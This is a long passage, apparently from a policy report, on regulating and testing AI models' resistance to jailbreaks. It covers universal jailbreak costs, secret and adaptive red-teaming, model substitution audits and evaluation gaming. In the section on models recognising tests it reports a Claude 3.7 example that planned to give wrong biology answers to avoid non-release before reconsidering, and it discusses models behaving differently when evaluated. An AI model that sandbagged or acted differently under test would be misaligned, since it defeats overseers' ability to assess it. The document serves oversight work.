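For Grok and Gemini, the cost is what the researchers spent running the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. That implies they spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says an attack costing $58 worked on Grok in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

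For the other two models, this calculation would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers instead estimated the least that an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. They assumed an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests, tests the promising ones thoroughly, and stops at the first success. By the same method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, in the domains where they found one. The two stronger models are therefore at least 24 times as expensive to break as Gemini and 68 times as expensive as Grok.

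The dollar figures are more useful as a ranking than as prices. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which lowers the estimates, and searches at random, which raises them. An organised group could also easily afford $14,000.

### Why the expert found more

A random combination often includes components that do nothing or make the attack less effective. The expert left these out and used components that had worked before. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's. Someone choosing at random would need about 56 attempts on average to find one, while the expert would need about two.

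Both searches divided their attempts almost evenly among the same 23 basic approaches, so the expert's advantage came from choosing what to combine with them. The expert also tended to do better on the models and domains where random search did better (the rank correlation was 0.93). Expert choice thus exposed the same weaknesses more strongly.

An advantage of random search for a mandate is that anyone can repeat it and calculate a margin of error, and a developer cannot complain that the tester picked attacks unfairly. But it underestimates what a skilled attacker can do. The expert's results reflect that danger more closely, though they depend on one person's experience, and another tester might have found more or fewer successful attacks.

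### What zero in 1,000 establishes

Random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Let *p* be the share of all combinations that would count as universal. The chance of finding none in 1,000 independent random draws is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

If more than 0.3% of combinations were universal, the search would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

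Finding no universal jailbreaks is strong evidence that they are rare in the collection, and that the two models are much better protected than Grok, for which 6.3% of combinations were universal. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so many could still exist. If one combination in 1,000 were universal, the search would have found none about 37% of the time.

The limit is also looser for any single approach. With 1,000 draws spread over 23 approaches, each got about 43. Zero successes in 43 draws rules out only success rates above about 7%, so one approach could succeed much more often than the overall figure suggests.

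The calculation covers only combinations of these 67 components. It doesn't cover attacks that change in response to the model's answers, which Timm and colleagues left out because they cost too much to run on this scale. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks that work on fewer than 75% of requests or that the judges missed. The expert's 500 combinations add useful evidence because they were far more dangerous to the other models, but the rule of three does not apply to hand-picked attacks.

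### What the testers keep secret

MLCommons keeps its attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the judge's exact configuration secret. Maple and colleagues warn that developers could otherwise train their models on the attacks or find answers that fool the judge. Outside auditors can see the material under controlled conditions.

Other parts are public, including MLCommons' list of attack categories and a downloadable practice set that contains all 264 harmful requests. A developer could train a model to refuse those requests in many different forms, which would raise the model's score without protecting it against other harmful requests. MLCommons plans to switch to requests from a secret set.

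A company that runs its own model can record the secret prompts that testers send and could train on them. This is one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which it could run without the developers' involvement. A mandate would also have to cover models that only their developers run, including most of the strongest ones. For those models, testers would need to either use each secret prompt only once or get a legal guarantee that the developer won't keep it.

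FAR.AI tested models on their developers' own systems and relies less on secrecy. It removed details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report but gave the tested companies the full version so they could fix the weaknesses. Its main protection against tuning to the test is the number of possible combinations. The 1,500 it tested were at most 0.0015% of the total, so FAR.AI could draw new ones each time, and memorising the old ones would not help much.

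A developer could still train its model to resist all 67 components and neglect other attacks, much as a carmaker can design for the permitted range of the on-road test. But the model would have to resist millions of combinations of those components that the developer had never seen, which makes the test much harder to pass by tuning than a fixed list.

### Newer results

The AI security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private and publishes results soon after a model's release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons:

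| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

None of these models would meet a 1% limit. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which is compatible with this result because getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding a method that works on most requests.

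Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of participants broke at least one model.

On 1 December, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines four public tests with its own test of common jailbreaks. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A model that refuses everything can't rank first, although it could in the MLCommons benchmark. But developers can train on the four public tests.

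A score can also go out of date without a new model release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has begun to test models repeatedly with the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' results stayed flat from early October to early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A developer can change the safeguards around a model at any time, so a mandate would need repeated tests, like the checks on cars already in use.

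### Do developers already tune to jailbreak tests?

Timm and colleagues state this most clearly. They expected exact copies of published jailbreaks to work less well, because AI companies patch attacks that circulate widely, so they adapted the jailbreaks instead. The underlying methods still worked in new versions. If they are right, a fixed test suite of well-known prompts would overestimate a model's resistance to attackers who make small changes. But this is the judgement of experienced testers, and they give no figures for how much better the new versions worked.

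The negative gaps in the MLCommons benchmark are weaker evidence. Training models to refuse familiar jailbreaks would likely produce such gaps, but so could a confused model or a mistaken judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's poor results in FAR.AI's stress test are also consistent with such training, but FAR.AI may have used stronger attacks.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records how OpenAI responded to one test. SecureBio tested an early version of the model with some of its safeguards switched off, and it rarely refused the requests in one biology benchmark. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After the report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the benchmark.

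OpenAI may have fixed a general weakness or trained the model to refuse that specific kind of request. A perfect score on the same benchmark is consistent with either explanation, but testing the model on new requests about the same danger could show which is right. The public was less exposed than the early result suggests, because versions with the full safeguards refused the requests throughout.

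The best evidence of tuning would be a comparison between published jailbreak prompts and new versions of similar difficulty, like the comparison of old and new coding problems that showed GPT-4 had memorised answers. A model that had improved in general would do about as well on both. Neither MLCommons nor FAR.AI reports such a comparison. Their results give good reason to think that developers block known attacks, but much less evidence that they do it to raise their scores.

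### The case for blocking known attacks

A filter that blocks a published jailbreak protects people even if a developer adds it only to pass a test. Unlike Volkswagen's emission controls, it keeps working after the test and stops anyone who copies that jailbreak from a forum.

Many attackers probably do just that. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says a person could find the components of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. It also says that defences exist for every weakness FAR.AI found, and that other companies already use them. Requiring all developers to adopt those defences could do a lot of good, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. If Grok and Gemini had resisted FAR.AI's attacks as well as Claude and GPT did, people with little skill would have had fewer models to turn to.

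How much protection a patch gives depends on how well it works against attacks other than the one it was written for. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards, such as monitors that check a model's reasoning and filters that check its answers. A filter that recognises dangerous information in an answer can stop new jailbreaks that would get past a filter that recognises only the wording of an old attack.

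Progress can also be uneven. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, a real improvement on a very dangerous subject. In each of the other four domains, the expert found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. If a mandate had required tests only for biology, the results would have looked like a complete success. The developer may have made biology its first priority, but under such a mandate it would have had little reason to go on to the other domains.

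## AI models that behave differently in tests and in use

A jailbreak score is useful only if the tested model behaves like the one people use. It may not, either because the developer submitted a different model for testing or because the same model detects the test and responds differently.

### Meta's leaderboard entry

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two models that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

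The announcement did say that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Outsiders could not use this version, and researchers then found in Meta's documentation that the company had optimised it for conversation, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena also tested the downloadable version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Scores on the leaderboard are often close together, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality. But someone who chose Maverick because it had come second would still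 have got a different model from the one that earned that rank.

A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI work, denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions and blamed their uneven quality on early problems at the services running them. In Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top of the ranking, and that the released version had not been tuned this way. He added that optimising too much for such benchmarks had not led to the best product. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down a ranking on which his model did badly, but he also admitted that his team could easily raise its score.

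When Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known this first-hand.

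LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. The Verge noted that the entry did not explicitly break the rules. But a year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the leaderboard, had published a policy limiting the ranking to models other people could use, which arguably excluded the experimental version.

Arena, formerly LMArena, now has stricter rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score at launch for a model it has not yet fully released to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version, but it must first discover the difference. This requirement was already in Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026.

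Ferrara classifies the Llama 4 entry as a defeat device because questions from LMArena went to one model and everyone else's went to another. That stretches the term, since no software had to recognise a test and Meta had labelled the entry experimental. The entry was more like a specially prepared prototype, disclosed in small print. Meta's reputation still suffered. When Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of the manipulated results and waited for independent experts to confirm the new ones.

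### Picking the best of 27

Meta had also tested many versions on LMArena before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models there between January and March 2025, and another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private models and the startup Reka had one. A developer could see the scores of all its versions and publish only the best. Neither side was neutral in the argument that followed, since most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google, and LMArena had a reputation to defend.

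Picking the best score helps even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. If a score's standard error is σ, the best of *N* identical models will on average score

true score + *c* × σ

where *c* is about 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so σ was about 10, and the best of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

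In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference was only noise. The difference was noise, but a developer with many attempts can benefit from noise. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage shrinks as more people vote. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena also pointed out that Singh and colleagues had chosen the simulated spread between versions arbitrarily. Neither side's figure measures what Meta gained.

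If versions of a model really differ, the gain from entering several and choosing the best does not disappear with more votes. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. LMArena considers this kind of selection good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true as long as votes on LMArena reflect what people need from a model elsewhere.

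A training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that gains on a test may not reflect broader improvement. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from LMArena's live leaderboard. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result does not apply to the live leaderboard. But a jailbreak mandate might well use a fixed set of prompts and an automated judge, which would make the ArenaHard result more relevant to it than results from the live leaderboard.

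LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Developers may still test as many versions as LMArena has room for. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, complained that LMArena's first reply had skipped the paper's most interesting point, that unpublished scores encourage developers to game the ranking.

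Private attempts would do more damage under a pass-or-fail rule. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1.5% of attacks, and the hypothetical 99% rule allows 1%. On 1,000 attacks, the model would give 15 harmful answers on average, but it would have about a 12% chance of giving ten or fewer and passing. If a developer tested 27 equally weak versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be above 95%. The chance would be lower on a fixed list of attacks, because the versions' results would be more alike. A regulator could largely remove this advantage by retesting the chosen version on new prompts, where it would again have only about a 12% chance of passing.

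### Checking which model is running

Anyone could download the released Llama 4 model and compare it with the leaderboard entry. That is impossible when a model runs only on its developer's computers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually can't control sampling or see internal logs either.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. Asking the model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often make it give a false name. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing style did no better than guessing when the provider had compressed the model to save memory. Compression also hardly changed benchmark scores. A statistical comparison of answers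 could detect some complete replacements, but failed when the provider replaced the model for only a fifth of requests.

Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could also recognise well-known audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. That would be a defeat device like Volkswagen's, with stored questions in place of stored driving cycles. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore proposes a check that asks ordinary questions, each only once.

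The newest method is more sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit in four steps:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable that model would find each answer. This "surprise" becomes a score, *z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.
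3. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The auditor cancels this shift by adjusting the copy's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3. If there are more than honest settings would produce, the provider has probably mixed in another model.

The audit raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on 26 services that appeared honest. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 prompts. The audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

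Inspectors of production cars can examine each car thoroughly, but cars are expensive, so the sample is small. If one car in ten differed from the approved type, an inspector who bought five would have a 41% chance of getting at least one of them. An auditor who sends 200 prompts to an AI service that uses a substitute model for 10% of its answers will receive about 20 answers from the substitute, but has to work out which they are. The provider can also switch models from one request to the next, whereas a car stays as it was when the inspector bought it.

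An auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to use *API-TAIL*. A regulator could require developers to deposit one with a trusted laboratory, or it could require them to run their models on secure hardware that certifies which software and model are loaded. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the strongest check, and found that it reduced total output by less than 3% when the computer was busy. Users would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

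Checking only the model would still be too narrow for a jailbreak mandate. *API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate changes to the standing instructions a provider gives its model, because honest providers make them too. But those instructions can affect what a model refuses, as can filters outside the model, so a developer could pass the identity check with the same model and weaker safeguards. Car inspectors would not accept the right engine with the catalyst missing, and a certificate for an AI system would likewise have to cover the filters and instructions as well as the model.

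### Models that recognise tests

Even if the tested product is the one on sale, the model may recognise the test. In an early study from 2025, summarised by Ferrara, Needham and colleagues measured whether leading models could tell that they were being evaluated and what the evaluation was for. The models did better than chance on both, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on recognising evaluations.

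This score, known as the AUC, means that the model has an 83% chance of rating a random test input as more test-like than a random input from real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The score is not the share of tests the model recognised, which depends on how readily the model calls something a test. If its ratings for tests and for real use followed two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.83 could recognise about 53% of tests while mistaking 10% of real use for a test.

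Partial recognition weakens a test without making it worthless. The coding assistant in the example by Kovařík and colleagues, with its even odds of being misaligned, illustrates this. Suppose a misaligned version writes insecure code on 1% of the tasks that it does not recognise as tests, and the assistant passes all 1,000 tests:

| Share of tests it recognises | Tests that count as evidence | Remaining chance that it is misaligned |
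|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 53% | 470 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 27% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition rate, a long series of tests would still have been informative. Google has released much stronger models since, and the table shows how quickly tests become uninformative as the recognition rate approaches 100%. The calculation also assumes that recognised tests are spread evenly across subjects. If a model recognised every test about biological weapons and none about fraud, its weapons results would be worthless even if its overall recognition rate was modest.

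A model may correctly identify a test when asked but never consider the question otherwise, so evidence that models change their behaviour has to come from what they do during tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers, then considered that this might be a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted the correct ones.

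Claude's final answers were honest, but they were weak evidence of what it would have done if it had not suspected a test. This is only one example, and a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its answers. Neo Research's findings on Chinese models are broader evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's answers.

For a jailbreak mandate, the concern is a model that refuses more often when it suspects a test, because its score would make its safeguards look stronger than they are in use. The negative gaps in the MLCommons benchmark are not evidence of this. A model that refuses a familiar jailbreak may have recognised the attack without recognising a test, in which case it would refuse a real attacker too.

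### Programmed and learned recognition

Engineers have built test recognition into many products besides cars. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones whose software raises performance during common benchmarks. They also describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges when reviewers tested them but rejected them after an update programmed to take effect only months later. This method didn't require test recognition, because the manufacturer could wait until the tests were over. An AI developer could do the same by weakening its safeguards after certification.

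Recognition can also develop without anybody planning it. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues describe, researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using people's judgement of whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to look as if it was grasping the object. An older example is a weed that came to resemble a crop because farmers pulled up the plants that looked different. The weed deceives farmers without understanding anything, and Kovařík and colleagues argue that a tester likewise need not settle whether an AI system has desires or real understanding, as long as the system behaves as if it were responding strategically to the test.

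Ferrara argues that ordinary training may produce test recognition in much the same way, because a model that learns to behave well on its training examples can also learn what an evaluation looks like. This is plausible, since published tests and discussions of them end up in training data. But models' ability to recognise tests does not establish which part of training caused it, or that the developer could have avoided it.

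Volkswagen's software contained stored test cycles that researchers could find. A model that has learned to recognise tests may contain nothing so easy to read, and the company may not know that it does this. An investigator could look for instructions or routing rules that mention a tester's account, and for training data that rewarded different answers in tests. If there were none, the company probably didn't intend the model to recognise tests, but its test score could be just as misleading.

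### Unrealistic tests

Many tests are unrealistic, so a model may do better on them without recognising that it is being tested. A test prompt may state a harmful request more crudely than a real user would, leave out the background that a real conversation contains, or come in a multiple-choice format that people rarely use outside exams. The model might then refuse the test prompt and answer the real one because the two are different. The old European driving cycle was similarly unrealistic.

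A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the request the same and changing one sign of a test at a time. Ferrara proposes such a protocol. It sorts the signs into groups, such as the format of the prompt, technical information sent with it, and hints about who is asking, and looks for a large change in behaviour when only one of them changes. If a model refused 99% of harmful requests from an account labelled as a tester's and 80% of the same requests from an ordinary account, an unrealistic prompt could not explain the difference. Changes to the prompt itself are harder to interpret, because a more natural prompt may also make a harmless purpose more believable.

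A test score can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use either because the test is unrealistic or because the model recognizes that it is being tested. More realistic prompts would fix the first problem and make recognition harder. But if the model responds to something outside the prompt, such as the account, the tester has to hide that as well.

### What intent would mean for liability

The US standards agency NIST takes a similar view of AI agents that exploit loopholes in tests. A solution that goes against the evaluator's intent makes the measurement less valid, whatever the model's intent, so NIST does not ask whether the model knew, or should have known, that the solution was not allowed. Another evaluator, Scale AI, noticed models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a site that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%.

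A regulator could therefore reject a score, or order a developer to fix a model, without proving that anyone meant to cheat. Penalties are harder to settle. If the law required a purpose, as the English diesel ruling did, it would cover a company that sent test prompts to a specially protected model, but probably not one whose model had learned to recognise tests by itself. Developers would then have a reason not to check whether their models recognise tests, because finding that they do and releasing them anyway would make the developers easier to accuse of intent.

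Strict liability would remove that reason, because the developer would be liable regardless of what it knew. It could also punish a developer for a fault that no available method would have found. A developer that searched carefully and reported what it found might pay more than one that kept quiet, because such a fault is much harder for outsiders to prove than a car's exhaust is to measure.

A law could require developers to correct any large gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use, whatever their intent, and reserve heavy fines for those that built the gap, hid it or ignored it. Developers would also have to document how they had checked whether their models recognize tests, much as Euro 7 requires carmakers to explain why their cars contain no manipulation device. Under such a law, Meta could hardly have denied that it tuned its leaderboard entry on purpose. The dispute would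 have been over whether the words "experimental chat version" were enough to disclose the tuning.

Responsibility would also depend on who made the switch. The services that *API-TAIL* audits are mostly run by independent companies using models that others developed. If such a company advertises a certified model but serves a cheaper one, the developer has done nothing wrong, and a rule that applied only to developers would not cover the company.

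## What unannounced and adaptive jailbreak testing would require

A law against gaps between how a model behaves in tests and in use has no effect until someone finds a gap, and a published list of attacks is a poor way to find one. A regulator could keep its prompts secret and hide when it tests and which accounts it uses. It could also employ adaptive attackers, who change each attempt based on the model's earlier answers. These measures block different ways of passing the tests without improving safeguards.

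### What each remedy blocks

Keeping test prompts secret stops a developer from training its model on the exact test, but a developer that knows a test is coming can still connect the tester to a different, better-protected model.

If testers hide their identity, a developer cannot tell their accounts from customers' and has to give both the same product. But the model may still recognise a test by the artificial style of the prompts. The developer can also still tune a filter to a published list of prompts, so that it blocks those prompts from any account.

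Adaptive attackers can expose a filter that was tuned to pass a test because they keep looking for wording that it does not block. But if they log in through a special testing account, they may spend weeks attacking safeguards that no customer has.

| Remedy | Tuning to the test | Test detection | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret prompts | Prevents memorising, but not neglect of untested subjects | Little effect | No effect |
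| Hidden timing and identity | No effect | Defeats detection by date or account, but not by the style of a prompt | Prevents it |
| Adaptive attackers | Expose it | Little effect | No effect |

A test that is meant to measure protection in use therefore needs all three.

### Fixed and adaptive results

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed or weak attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tested each defence separately and allowed attackers a lot of computing power. Commercial systems combine several defences, so the 90% figure doesn't estimate how often those systems would fail. But a regulator relying on the original tests would have approved most of the 12 defences.

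Stronger systems show a similar pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, including nearly all those that used fixed disguises. Adaptive attacks caused most of the failures.

A fixed test also favours models that came out after it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test built from prompts that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI expected the older models to do badly, since the prompts targeted them. Astra's score is weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks designed for it. It is still better evidence than a score on prompts the model has already seen, because half the prompts came from an attacker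 that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training.

These tests covered the model alone, without the filters that OpenAI runs around it. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own service and found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts. The attacks were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a verdict can depend heavily on whether the tester attacks the model alone or the full product.

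### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that got one system to help with biological misuse. The other system took roughly 40 times the effort, with more than seven hours of work and a new method.

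Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gives further comparisons:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful subjects against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

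Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. These figures date from 2025, and the best systems may take longer to jailbreak now.

The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A law that allowed no universal jailbreaks would have banned all of those systems, so a workable rule has to say how much effort a system must withstand. It also needs a separate minimum for each subject, because the same model might withstand five hours of effort on one subject and only ten minutes on another.

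### Access to what customers get

Testers need to buy their accounts as ordinary customers do. The four private organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards for OpenAI instead used a special interface that showed them which layer had blocked a request. This helped them search for weaknesses more systematically than a customer could. They found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI could tell which requests came from them.

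A regulator's testers could attack the system through the special interface and then repeat a random share of those attacks from ordinary accounts, much as engineers in Gujarat re-checked the auditors' readings. If the system refused 95% of the attacks through the interface but 80% from ordinary accounts, the developer would have to explain the difference.

Ordinary accounts don't all face the same safeguards, though. OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and may suspend them, while it gives vetted researchers more freedom. A tester who attacks for hours may therefore face stricter safeguards than at the start. Real attackers would too, so the added restrictions count as part of the protection. But attackers can open new accounts, so the rules would have to specify how many a tester may use.

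*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 proposal from the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting on safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model. A certificate for the chat service would then not automatically cover the version that businesses build into their own products. GovAI also wants developers to report how often safeguards block harmless requests, which would show whether a model passes by refusing too much.

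### Fresh prompts

Because developers can record test prompts, each prompt stays secret only until its first use. Suppose a regulator tests six companies four times a year with 200 prompts each time. It would need 4,800 prompts a year if it never reused one, but only 800 if it sent all six companies the same 200 within a few days in each round.

Simultaneous testing works only if the companies don't warn each other. Some already have an agreement to share information about jailbreaks, brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This sharing is good for safety and a regulator should not discourage it, so the regulator would have to finish each round of testing before prompts could spread.

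The regulator can also check for leaks by holding back some prompts from each batch and sending them months later alongside those it has already used. If a model refuses 99% of the used prompts but only 85% of equally difficult unused ones, either the used prompts leaked or the developer trained on them. Either way, the regulator should discard the used prompts. It should also record which staff and contractors have seen each prompt, so it can trace leaks.

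Even if developers don't cheat, the supply of secret test jailbreaks shrinks, because developers need to see the successful ones to fix them, and those are then no longer secret.

### The attacker's budget

An adaptive test has no natural end, because an attacker who has failed for ten hours might succeed in the eleventh. The rules have to set a time limit, and that limit largely decides who passes. In the UK institute's comparison, the better-protected system would have passed a four-hour test and the other would have failed, but both would have failed a much longer one. Choosing the limit is a political decision about how much protection to demand, as choosing the conformity factor was for cars.

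The budget could be set in hours or, as in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in dollars. Hours alone would be a weak limit because an expert with an automated search can try far more prompts in an hour than one who types each by hand. A rule could cap both working time and computing. Developers can spend much more than a regulator is likely to. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one chip for almost 23 years. That estimate counts only the computing used by the model under attack.

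GovAI outlines "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a model is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. A regulator could set a time budget for each level, perhaps ten hours for a lone amateur and several hundred for an organised group. A model with little dangerous knowledge might need to meet only the lowest level.

### Trained testers and repeatable judging

The testers must be skilled enough that their failure to break a system is evidence that the system is robust. Before they test a new system, a regulator could make them attack a stored copy of a model whose safeguards have weaknesses the regulator already knows. Anyone who couldn't break it in the agreed time would need more training.

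Judgments about whether an answer is harmful also have to be repeatable, because automated judges can wrongly flag enough harmless answers to fail a model that gave no harmful ones. The regulator would need a written definition of a harmful answer and a full record of each attack. Testers should also repeat a successful jailbreak several times soon after finding it, because the developer may later change its safeguards.

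In the 2026 study of Anthropic's models, three AI judges voted on every apparent success. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will wrongly flag only about 0.7% of harmless answers (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). Similar judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the real reduction is smaller, and people should still review any answer that could lead to a fine or the loss of a company's licence.

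In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates the severity of cyberattack-related jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise. A jailbreak's level can change even if the model doesn't. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

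### The right of reply

Companies currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they don't publish. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that this gives companies a reason to play down what outsiders find. It calls for published grading rules and a way to appeal grades to an independent expert.

If a regulator graded the results, the developer would need a way to appeal. The developer should see the full record of the attack and be able to argue that the answer was harmless or inaccurate, or that the testers exceeded their budget. It should have to fix the jailbreak before the appeal is decided, because otherwise it could dispute a dangerous jailbreak for months while people kept using it.

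### Tests after release

Safeguards can change after certification, for example if the developer loosens them to reduce complaints about refusals. Attackers also improve, as Davies points out, so a system that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time now.

Testing on random dates helps catch temporary changes. If a developer weakens its safeguards for one month of the year, a single test on a random day has about an 8% chance of falling in that month. With four tests on independently chosen days, the chance that at least one falls in that month is about 29% (1 − (11/12)⁴). If the weak period matched a calendar month, testing on one random day in every calendar month would guarantee that a test fell in it.

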